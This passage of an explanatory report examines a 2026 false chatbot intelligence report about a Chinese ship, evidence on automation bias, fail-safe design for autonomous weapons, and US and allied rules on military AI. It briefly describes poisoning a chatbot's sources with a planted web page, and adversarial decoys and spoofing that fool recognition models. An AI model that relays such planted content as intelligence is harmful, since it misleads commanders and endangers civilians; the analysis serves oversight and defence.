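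Cross-checking uses one model to look for errors in another's work. If each of two models misses 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will miss the same claim only 1 percent of the time, but if they make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10 percent. Shared mistakes are likely, because every model that Zahraei and colleagues tested was less faithful to claims it disbelieved, and most of those that Belem and colleagues tested tended to exaggerate certainty. Two models that read the same forged document can also reach the same false conclusion. Separate searches in different archives would give more protection than having a second model check the same eight passages.

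Models are also imperfect judges. GPT-5.4, the best of three judges that Solopova and colleagues compared, matched a human expert's grade 63 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the expert. The experts often disagreed with each other about whether an answer was good or merely acceptable. An automatic checker can flag suspicious sentences, but a person still has to check them against the documents.

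## The false intelligence report of 2026 and the evidence on human checking

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used a chatbot to produce the report, and the finding was false. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

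### From manifest to boarding party

The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), which recounts CNN's story, the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was connected to a nuclear weapons programme. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* explains that the analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.

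The second use of AI made the finding look as if an analyst had weighed the evidence, but it added no evidence. It may also have removed signs of doubt, as language models often do when they rewrite text. This remains a guess because nobody has published either the chatbot's first answer or the finished report.

Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials did not look more closely at the report until then. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

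The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but CNN's text, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints in part, credits the officials. The mistake had therefore already got past its author and everyone who planned the operation.

### What remains unknown

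There is no official account of the incident. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based command that distributed the report, did not answer CNN's questions. A Pentagon official later said the department was committed to rigorous checks of all intelligence, but declined to discuss specific reports or alleged plans, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). Dozens of news outlets have repeated the story, but their accounts all come from the same four people.

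CNN could not find out which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government system. It also did not learn what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the ship's destination is unknown.

Without these details, outsiders cannot tell what kind of error the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot made up the conclusion. But it may have combined an intercept about one ship with the manifest of another, mistaken equipment with ordinary industrial uses for weapon parts, or repeated a false statement from a public website. A better model might avoid mixing up the ships or misidentifying the equipment, but it might still repeat the false statement.

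No report alleges that an enemy manipulated the chatbot or its sources, so the public evidence points to an ordinary error. But an enemy could cause a similar error deliberately by planting a false web page. If a chatbot mixes public web pages with classified intercepts, the planted page can end up in a secret report whose readers don't know that part of it came from the open internet.

### Why a rare alarm needs outside confirmation

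Like a search for a few launchers among many trucks, a search for nuclear cargo can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons. A tool correctly flags 99 percent of those ships and wrongly flags 1 percent of all the others. The share of its alarms that are true is:

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0098, or about 1 percent

Among a million ships, 100 carry such parts, and the tool flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 innocent ships.

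Further checks improve the odds quickly if their errors are independent of the tool's. In this table, each check is as accurate as the tool, and a ship stays on the list only if every check flags it.

| Checks so far | Guilty ships still flagged | Innocent ships still flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| One independent check | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
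| Two independent checks | 97 | 1 | 99% |

An independent check could be a port's loading records, an inspector's photograph or a second intercept from a different source. Asking the same chatbot again, or a colleague who reads only the finished report, is not an independent check. If the second check accepts half of the tool's false alarms because it relies on the same material, about 5,000 innocent ships stay on the list and only 2 percent of the remaining alarms are true.

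The example assumes that the tool examines every ship, but the analyst may have had a reason to suspect this one. If one in 100 suspected ships carries weapon parts, half of the tool's alarms are true before anyone checks them. The real odds are unknown because CNN's sources did not explain why the analyst was looking at the ship, and nobody has measured how often chatbots misread manifests.

How much confirmation is needed also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Boarding a ship is itself a way to check its cargo, and searching a small smuggling boat may do little harm if the boat is empty. It is far more dangerous for armed Americans to search a Chinese ship during a war. One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war".

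### How readily people accept a machine's answer

A human reviewer is an independent check only if they do not simply adopt the machine's answer. The largest test of this in a national-security setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser seemed.

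People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected the results.

This pattern is a reason for concern about the Pentagon's plans. In a memo on its AI strategy, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon promises to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel". Many of them will have just enough experience to trust a chatbot too much. However, Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public on pictures of aircraft, and trained analysts may behave differently when they read text.

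Advice can change people's minds even when it contains no information. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked more than 500 people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in briefly displayed images and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave an answer that the researchers had chosen at random. When it disagreed with participants, they usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to little better than guessing.

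The participants were not soldiers, and nobody's life was at stake. They had also seen each image only briefly, so they had good reason to doubt their memories. An analyst who has the manifest can look at it again, which should make bad advice easier to resist.

People also accept wrong answers from chatbots when they have everything they need to find the right one. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites research by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton business school on what they call "cognitive surrender". In their experiments, they gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Some people could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

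In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects held for every task, the assistant would raise the average score whenever it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time:

25 × 0.375 − 15 × 0.625 = 0

An office's average accuracy could therefore improve after it introduced a chatbot, even as its staff became worse at catching the chatbot's mistakes. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Washington Technology goes further, writing that users rely on AI even when they know it is wrong. The experiment is better evidence that people accept false answers without noticing, because the researchers did not tell participants which answers were false.

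Chatbots may add to the problem by reinforcing a user's existing theory. Washington Technology also describes a Princeton study in which Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths asked 557 people to use a chatbot to find the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. By default, the chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted the person's current guess. People who instead received examples drawn without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often. Batista and Griffiths concluded that the chatbot's default behaviour left people more confident but "no closer to the truth".

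For example, an analyst who asks whether a ship's cargo could be part of a nuclear programme may get a list of reasons why it could. It would be more useful to ask what else the cargo might be. CNN did not report how the analyst in the 2026 case phrased the question, so there is no evidence that the phrasing caused the error.

Professional experience offers only limited protection against errors that come from trusting automated systems. In a flight-simulator study published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that airline pilots also made them. Some pilots later remembered seeing other signs that supported a false automated warning, although those signs had never appeared. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that experienced intelligence analysts may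 stop using the intuition that helps them recognise rare exceptions.

### Do more time, training or sources help?

Reviewers need enough time to open the original documents, but time alone does not make them do so. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave put people under time pressure. Accuracy fell among those who worked alone, and a correct assistant made up for some of the loss. A wrong assistant lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. In the third experiment, payment for right answers and immediate feedback improved performance, but people still made errors by following the assistant.

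Analysts face similar pressure. CNN's sources warned that demands for faster intelligence could make analysts more likely to accept AI conclusions without enough checking, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The experiments support this warning, but they also suggest that slowing down will not solve the problem if analysts spend the extra time reading the same polished answer.

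Training works better when people experience the machine's failures. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 engineering students run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Students who saw the adviser fail a few times during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

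A 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews did no better than people working alone. A second signature on an intelligence report may therefore add little protection if both people rely on the same machine. In the same study, training about automation bias reduced how often people followed a wrong instruction, but it did not help them notice problems that the automation had failed to report.

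Showing sources seems more promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people who answered questions with the help of a language model. Explanations from the model made people rely on it more, whether its answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources. They also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, probably because the contradiction alerted them to a problem.

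When people check a model's claims, the original sources matter more than the model's account of them. Chenglei Si and colleagues studied 80 online workers, who checked factual claims faster with explanations from a language model than with search results, and about as accurately. But they trusted the explanations too much when these were wrong. Giving them both was no better than giving them search results alone.

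Sources help only if the reader opens them, because AI-written citations are often wrong. In intelligence work, some readers may lack the clearance to see an intercept, so they have to trust the sentence that describes it.

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar measures with 199 people. The measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them least. An analyst could write down what a manifest shows before asking a chatbot about it. A headquarters that judges its analysts by how many reports they produce will be tempted to drop this step.

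None of these experiments tested military analysts with classified documents and a real operation at stake. They provide stronger evidence for clear sources and a separate first judgement than for general advice to be careful. It is unknown how many false intelligence reports either measure would stop.

### Did the human check work?

The case can be read as reassuring. Officials went back to the underlying intelligence before anyone boarded the ship, recognised the mistake and stopped. Commanders treated a chatbot's finding as a reason to prepare an operation, which is sensible if the alleged cargo is dangerous and might soon be out of reach. Preparation can include further checks. On this view, the military had aircraft in the air so that it could act if the finding was confirmed, and the mistake wasted only some fuel and staff time.

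But several earlier checks had failed. The analyst missed the error, and the report then circulated without anyone noticing that a chatbot had identified the cargo. No source has explained why officials took another look. The military can expect the same check next time if the rules required officials to re-read the original intelligence before boarding a foreign ship. If they looked again only because one official happened to find the claim odd, the next false report may not be caught.

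The late discovery could well have been luck, but the timing does not prove that. Final reviews often take place shortly before an operation because that is when commanders must decide. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that one human check worked after others had failed. Nobody outside the military knows how reliable that check is.

One success is very little evidence of how reliable human review is. A final review that caught only one false report in five would still produce a reassuring story like this one from time to time. Geo News repeats a claim by CNN's sources that similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but it doesn't report how many errors there were or what share people caught in time, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

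Adding reviewers helps only if each of them looks at the evidence. If three people each notice 60 percent of errors independently, only 6 percent of errors get past all three:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

If the second and third reviewers merely trust the first, 40 percent get through. The approval form has three signatures in both cases.

The mistake about the ship was also more likely to be corrected than a mistake about many military targets would be. A boarding party would have seen the cargo and could have discovered the mistake, though perhaps after a violent confrontation. A missile strike may destroy the evidence along with the target, and its planners may have only minutes, so they cannot rely on an official to reopen the file at the last moment.

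### A patchwork of verification rules

The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 already requires US intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, and distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements. Directive 206 requires source references in finished analysis. A chatbot's conclusion about a manifest is a judgement, and a report that follows these standards should present it as one. It is unclear whether the special operations report counted as finished analysis under these directives, or what sources it listed.

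The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI call for systems that are traceable, reliable and governable, and for personnel to exercise appropriate judgement. If a system were traceable, a reader could find out which model the analyst used, what the analyst asked it and which passages supported the answer. In this case, officials apparently learned that AI had been involved only after they began investigating the report.

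Schuler, citing CNN, reports that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. A common standard could let offices use different software but require every AI-assisted report to carry a label and link each important claim to its original source. A headquarters receiving a report from elsewhere would then know what its author had checked.

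Some variation in checks is reasonable. A clerk who uses a chatbot to shorten a supply list does not need the same checks as an analyst who identifies weapons on a foreign ship. But the receiving commander needs to know which checks took place, and cannot tell from a standard report format if every office fills it in under different rules. The case for a common minimum set of checks is strongest where a report could lead to the use of force.

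On 16 September, two days before CNN published its story, witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). A person can approve a target in seconds without authenticating it, which requires establishing that the information behind it is genuine, current and about the right place.

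Staffing partly determines whether authentication can keep up with targeting. US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. If one person took 30 minutes to authenticate each target, a figure assumed here for illustration, checking them all would take about 500 hours. About 21 people working at any one time could do that in a day, and staff could check many fixed targets before a war begins. Adding people would help less with a target that has just appeared, because the steps of a single check often have to be done in order.

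The ship incident suggests that speed is only part of the problem. The military had time to circulate a report, plan an operation and launch aircraft, yet apparently nobody re-read the underlying intelligence until the end. Shen Yi of Fudan University put more emphasis on speed, saying that the advantages of military AI become risks when speed comes before verification, in Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

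Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations of the ship incident and the strike on the school in Minab. They want Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. With unrestricted access, an inspector could compare the analyst's chat log with the manifest and the finished report, and ask the officials who stopped the operation why they looked again.

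## Fail-safe design and what national rules require

A *fail-safe* design brings a system to a less dangerous state when it fails or when someone interferes with it. If a lift's cable breaks, for example, brakes clamp the car to its rails so the passengers can wait safely. A weapon has no equivalent safe state, because it may leave the people it protects exposed if it stops and may hit the wrong target if it carries on.

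| Response | Where it helps | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The system is unsure what it has found | An air-defence battery lets a real missile through |
| Return to base | A drone has lost its link but knows its position | False satellite signals lead it elsewhere, or the enemy follows it home |
| Land | A drone over empty ground is low on power | The enemy captures it and studies its software |
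| Stop | A ground vehicle cannot tell what is ahead | It blocks the vehicles behind it or becomes an easy target |
| Deactivate | A munition has missed its target | Its explosive stays on the ground, where civilians may find it |
| Self-destruct | A munition is about to leave its permitted area | The blast or debris hits people below |
| Hand over to a person | The operator has a working link and time to look | The enemy has jammed the link, or the operator has only seconds to decide |

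Even stopping can cause an accident. In a 2025 US Navy test off California, one autonomous boat stalled and another ran into it. Designers can combine responses, for example by making a drone hold fire, try for 30 seconds to restore its link and then fly home. But they have to choose the sequence before the mission, without knowing what will be beneath the drone when it loses its link.

### A drone that loses its link

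The choice is hardest when jamming cuts off a drone on its way to attack. Suppose the drone has a probability p of hitting the right target if it continues. G is the value of hitting the right target, and H is the harm of hitting a wrong one. On average, continuing does more good than harm if:

p × G > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H ÷ (G + H)

A commander who considers a wrong hit nine times as bad as a right hit is good should let the drone continue only if the chance that it has the right target is above 90 percent. The drone might meet that standard against tanks in open desert, but not on a road full of civilian trucks. Software cannot work out by itself how good a right hit is or how bad a wrong one is, because that depends on military and moral judgements. The law of war also forbids some attacks whatever the average result.

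The formula leaves out the enemy's reaction. If drones always abort when they lose their link, the enemy can defeat them all with a jammer. In this invented example, a force launches 100 drones and the enemy jams 60 of them. Operators had already selected targets for 40 of the 60. Drones attack the right target 95 percent of the time if an operator selected it, and 50 percent of the time if they have to find it themselves.

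| Rule for jammed drones | Right targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked | Drones that abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abort | 38 | 2 | 60 |
| Continue only to a target that an operator selected | 76 | 4 | 20 |
| Always continue | 86 | 14 | 0 |

The middle rule produces ten fewer correct attacks than the last one, but also ten fewer wrong ones. It also gives the enemy less reason to jam, since most jammed drones still attack. The drones in Operation Spiderweb worked roughly this way. The rule depends on the operator having chosen correctly and on the target not having changed since then. For example, a bus may have pulled up beside the launcher after the video link failed.

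### When the software is confidently wrong

Many designs trigger a fail-safe when the recognition model's confidence is low. For example, a drone might be programmed to hold fire whenever its confidence score is below 0.9. If fog reduces the score to 0.6, the drone holds fire as intended. But if a decoy scores 0.97, the fail-safe does not trigger and the drone attacks the decoy.

Deliberate attacks often produce this kind of error, as in the early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. Raising the threshold would prevent some of these errors, but it would also reject many real targets, and an enemy could design a decoy that scores above the new threshold.

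Software can also check for signs of manipulation, such as a picture unlike anything in the training data. This helps most with unfamiliar conditions, but an enemy who knows the check can design around it, as Xie and colleagues did with their umbrella pattern.

A more dependable fail-safe uses information that the recognition model does not supply. A force can limit the area in which a weapon may attack, how long it may search, what types of target it may attack and how many times. These limits apply even when the model is certain. For a weapon that searches an area for missile launchers, the expected number of civilian trucks it mistakes for launchers is:

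trucks per square kilometre × area searched × share of trucks misidentified

With two trucks per square kilometre, an area of 50 square kilometres and an error rate of 5 percent, the weapon would misidentify five trucks on average. Cutting the area to 5 square kilometres reduces the figure to 0.5 without any improvement in the model. A time limit also reduces errors. If 20 new trucks enter the area every hour, each extra hour of searching adds one expected error.

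A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage when all other safeguards fail. A drone that explodes on impact can attack only once, but a swarm needs a shared cap because a hundred drones running the same model may all make the same mistake.

The limits need their own trustworthy data. An enemy who falsifies a drone's satellite position by a kilometre also shifts the boundary of its permitted area by a kilometre, so the drone should check that position against its inertial sensors. Target type is the hardest limit to keep independent, since the recognition model usually decides what type of object it has found. The Israeli Harpy drone avoids this problem. Just Security describes it as a weapon from the early 1990s that searches for and destroys radar transmitters. A truck that emits no radar signal is therefore safe from the Harpy even if it looks like a launcher, though a decoy transmitter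 could still attract the drone.

None of these limits would have protected the school in Minab, because almost any permitted area drawn around the neighbouring naval base would have included it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules for autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires tests showing that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Weapons that use AI must also be resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. If the developer changes the software, testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features.

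The directive counts jamming, spoofing and decoys as possible causes of failure, along with software errors and human mistakes, so a weapon that attacks a decoy has failed even if its program ran as written. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which the directive does not quantify, while still meeting the mission's objectives. They do not have to achieve the lowest possible risk, and the directive explicitly rejects achieving safety by never attacking.

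Its closest equivalent to a fail-safe rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within the period, area and other constraints that the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the weapon's only permitted option is to end the attack.

However, losing the link does not by itself trigger the rule, so a jammed drone may continue while it is still within its permitted area and time. The 2012 version of the directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version drops that wording, though an operator must still select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets.

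The rule also does little about errors made with high confidence. If a drone mistakes a truck for a launcher inside its permitted area, nothing triggers a stop, because its system detects no breach of its constraints.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this approval process. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment. Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, would probably be exempt. Exempt weapons still have to meet the testing requirements.

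The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's general requirements for testing and legal review. The U.S. Congress provision *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would add a section to federal law requiring the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers, but the notice would not show whether the weapon was safe.

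Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2012 version never used that phrase, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and the 2023 version doesn't either. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch by choosing where and when to use the weapon.

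### Whether the directive has changed

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up military and intelligence use of AI. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued new rules without publishing them.

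The order followed the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy also directed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), this implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The strategy emphasizes speed, but neither it nor the June order abolishes the directive's tests, though a revision could shorten them.

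Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth in June that hasty changes could endanger American troops and civilians. An enemy might cause a friendly-fire incident or civilian deaths in an allied country so that the ally withdraws American access to its bases or airspace. The enemy would gain more from the political reaction than from the weapon's failure. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, but cited no case of an enemy doing this.

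Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons whatever the directive required. The military does have that incentive, especially when a failure could kill the weapon's own users. The incentive is weaker for errors that only an enemy's deception would expose, because a weapon can pass ordinary trials and be in service for years before anyone tries to fool it.

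### Which rules cover software that only advises

The directive applies to weapon systems. It excludes unarmed drones and software that is not part of a weapon, such as software that writes intelligence summaries. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking them. The same recognition model could therefore be subject to the directive on an armed drone but not on a surveillance drone or a headquarters computer.

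CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes closing this gap by treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system. This would reflect how much a strike can depend on the software's recommendation. It could also require a weapons review of the Maven Smart System each time its software changes substantially. A narrower rule could cover only the functions that propose or rank targets.

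The Pentagon's five principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to all its AI capabilities. The "governable" principle requires the department to design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Deactivation suits a vehicle better than software that writes intelligence summaries, because switching off the software does not recall a false report that headquarters have already received. A useful fail-safe for such software would withhold claims that no source passage supports, record who received each report and warn them if it turns out to be wrong.

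NSPM-11 covers intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Robustness includes performance outside the conditions the system was designed for, which is a stricter test than most laboratory benchmarks. But the memorandum sets no minimum scores and leaves the test methods to later guidance.

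Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, which requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. A broader British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the situation. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. Their governability principle closely resembles the Pentagon's. The British and NATO rules concern AI in defence generally, so they appear to cover decision support and summaries too. Their wording leaves commanders to decide how much oversight is appropriate.

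Legal weapons reviews assess whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol, including Britain, to conduct them. The United States has not joined, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and a full one before use. Reviewers need evidence of how the weapon behaves, so if its tests included no decoys or spoofing, they cannot tell whether it would still distinguish soldiers from civilians when an enemy tries to confuse it. Software that only recommends targets may never receive such a review, because armed forces might not classify it as a weapon.

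| Rules | Weapons | Decision support and summaries | Main safeguard if a system goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Only functions that are part of a weapon | End the attack or consult an operator |
| Pentagon AI principles | Yes | Yes | Disengage or deactivate the system |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | Yes | Monitor the system and correct it |
| British JSP 936 | Yes | Apparently | Appropriate human oversight |
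| NATO principles | Yes | Apparently | Human responsibility and the ability to deactivate |
| Legal weapons reviews | Yes | Often not | None during use; the review takes place beforehand |

The weapons rules in Directive 3000.09 do not cover the whole US government. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that they do not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

### The bill before Congress

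Congress could turn parts of the directive into law, so that a defense secretary could not change them alone. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defense bill. The rules largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

According to the Arms Control Association, the draft requires systems that operators can supervise and stop, with "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". Systems must also record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. A central register would list failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft forbids using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it in nuclear targeting. NOTUS reported that the draft would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks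 without appropriate human judgement, so it would also cover some decision support. The draft doesn't explain what that judgement would involve.

Manual control is only one kind of fail-safe, and it fails when jamming cuts the link. For the rule to protect against a jammed drone too, Congress would have to specify what the drone must do on its own. The register could be more useful, because near misses are much more common than disasters and so can reveal a weakness before anyone dies, if units report them honestly.

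The June draft is evidence of what the committee wanted, not of what the final law will require, because negotiators can keep, change or drop a committee's proposals. The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones.

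### Can a supplier set limits?

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who decides when a model is reliable enough for a weapon. In early 2026, the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that it should not knowingly supply a product that would put soldiers and civilians at risk.

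The Pentagon held that elected governments and military commanders, not companies, should decide how to use lawful tools. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief called it undemocratic for Anthropic to limit the military use of Claude. An official also told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully.

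The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld a second designation, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

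NSPM-11 addresses this concern by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or enemy can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system their staff depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although temporary waivers are possible. Former Pentagon officials told Freedberg that the memorandum clearly reflects the dispute with Anthropic.

The two sides' strongest arguments concern different problems. A commander in battle needs to know that a supplier cannot switch off a system from outside, so there is a good case for the military controlling the off switch. But military control does not make the model more reliable. The supplier may know more about how often its model fails, while the armed force knows more about the operating conditions and the enemy. Joint tests under those conditions, with shared results, would be better evidence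 of reliability than either side's confidence.

The dispute also shows how limits in a contract differ from limits in law. If suppliers must accept any lawful use, only legislation and government policy can limit that use. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that NSPM-11 places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with an outside regulator. The same department can then write the policy, grant the waivers and judge whether its weapons comply.

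### Arguments over mandatory fail-safes

The case for mandatory fail-safes is that a weapon cannot detect all its own errors. Limits on where and how long it operates, and on how many attacks it makes, reduce the harm from errors that nobody predicted, whether an enemy or a software fault caused them. These limits may also make commanders more willing to use autonomous weapons, because commanders can estimate the worst outcome in advance.

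Critics object that such limits make weapons less effective. A drone with a small search area may miss a launcher that has moved, and a battery that waits for confirmation may let a missile through. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that technology could make a new policy outdated within six months, and that American policy also has to respond to what adversaries introduce.

This is a strong argument against a single fixed response for every weapon, but a weaker one against always requiring some limits. The commander can set a larger area in open desert than in a city, and the law can require someone to set the area and record the reason. The directive's rule on time and area already works roughly this way. Wrong attacks also reduce effectiveness, since they waste munitions and can kill friendly troops. In the invented drone example, the rule that allowed attacks only on selected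 targets kept 76 of the 86 correct attacks and prevented most of the wrong ones.

Another objection is that an enemy can trigger the fail-safe on purpose. A jammer that makes every drone turn back works as well as an air-defence missile and costs much less per drone. An enemy might also forge a stop command, or send false satellite signals that make a vehicle's navigation system place it outside its permitted area.

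Designers can make this harder by encrypting commands and by choosing triggers that the enemy cannot easily control, such as an onboard clock, which is much harder to manipulate than a radio link. They can also use a milder response first. For example, a drone that cannot confirm its position could keep searching for landmarks but not attack. None of these measures removes the weakness completely, and red teams such as SABER's could measure how much remains. A forced abort is usually less harmful than a forced attack on the wrong target, except when the weapon is defending people against an attack already under way.

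Compliance is also hard to verify. Just Security gives the example of Altius drones from the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Inspecting the drone would not show whether its users follow that procedure, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on how the directive's review process applied to any particular weapon.

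The problem is most serious between countries, where it also affects the UN's draft text on deactivation. Within one country, inspectors with security clearances can read the software, examine records of past attacks and test whether a drone stops at its boundary. They can do this while keeping the triggers secret, since publishing them would help an enemy. The Senate committee's draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

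## International negotiations on limits and shutdown requirements

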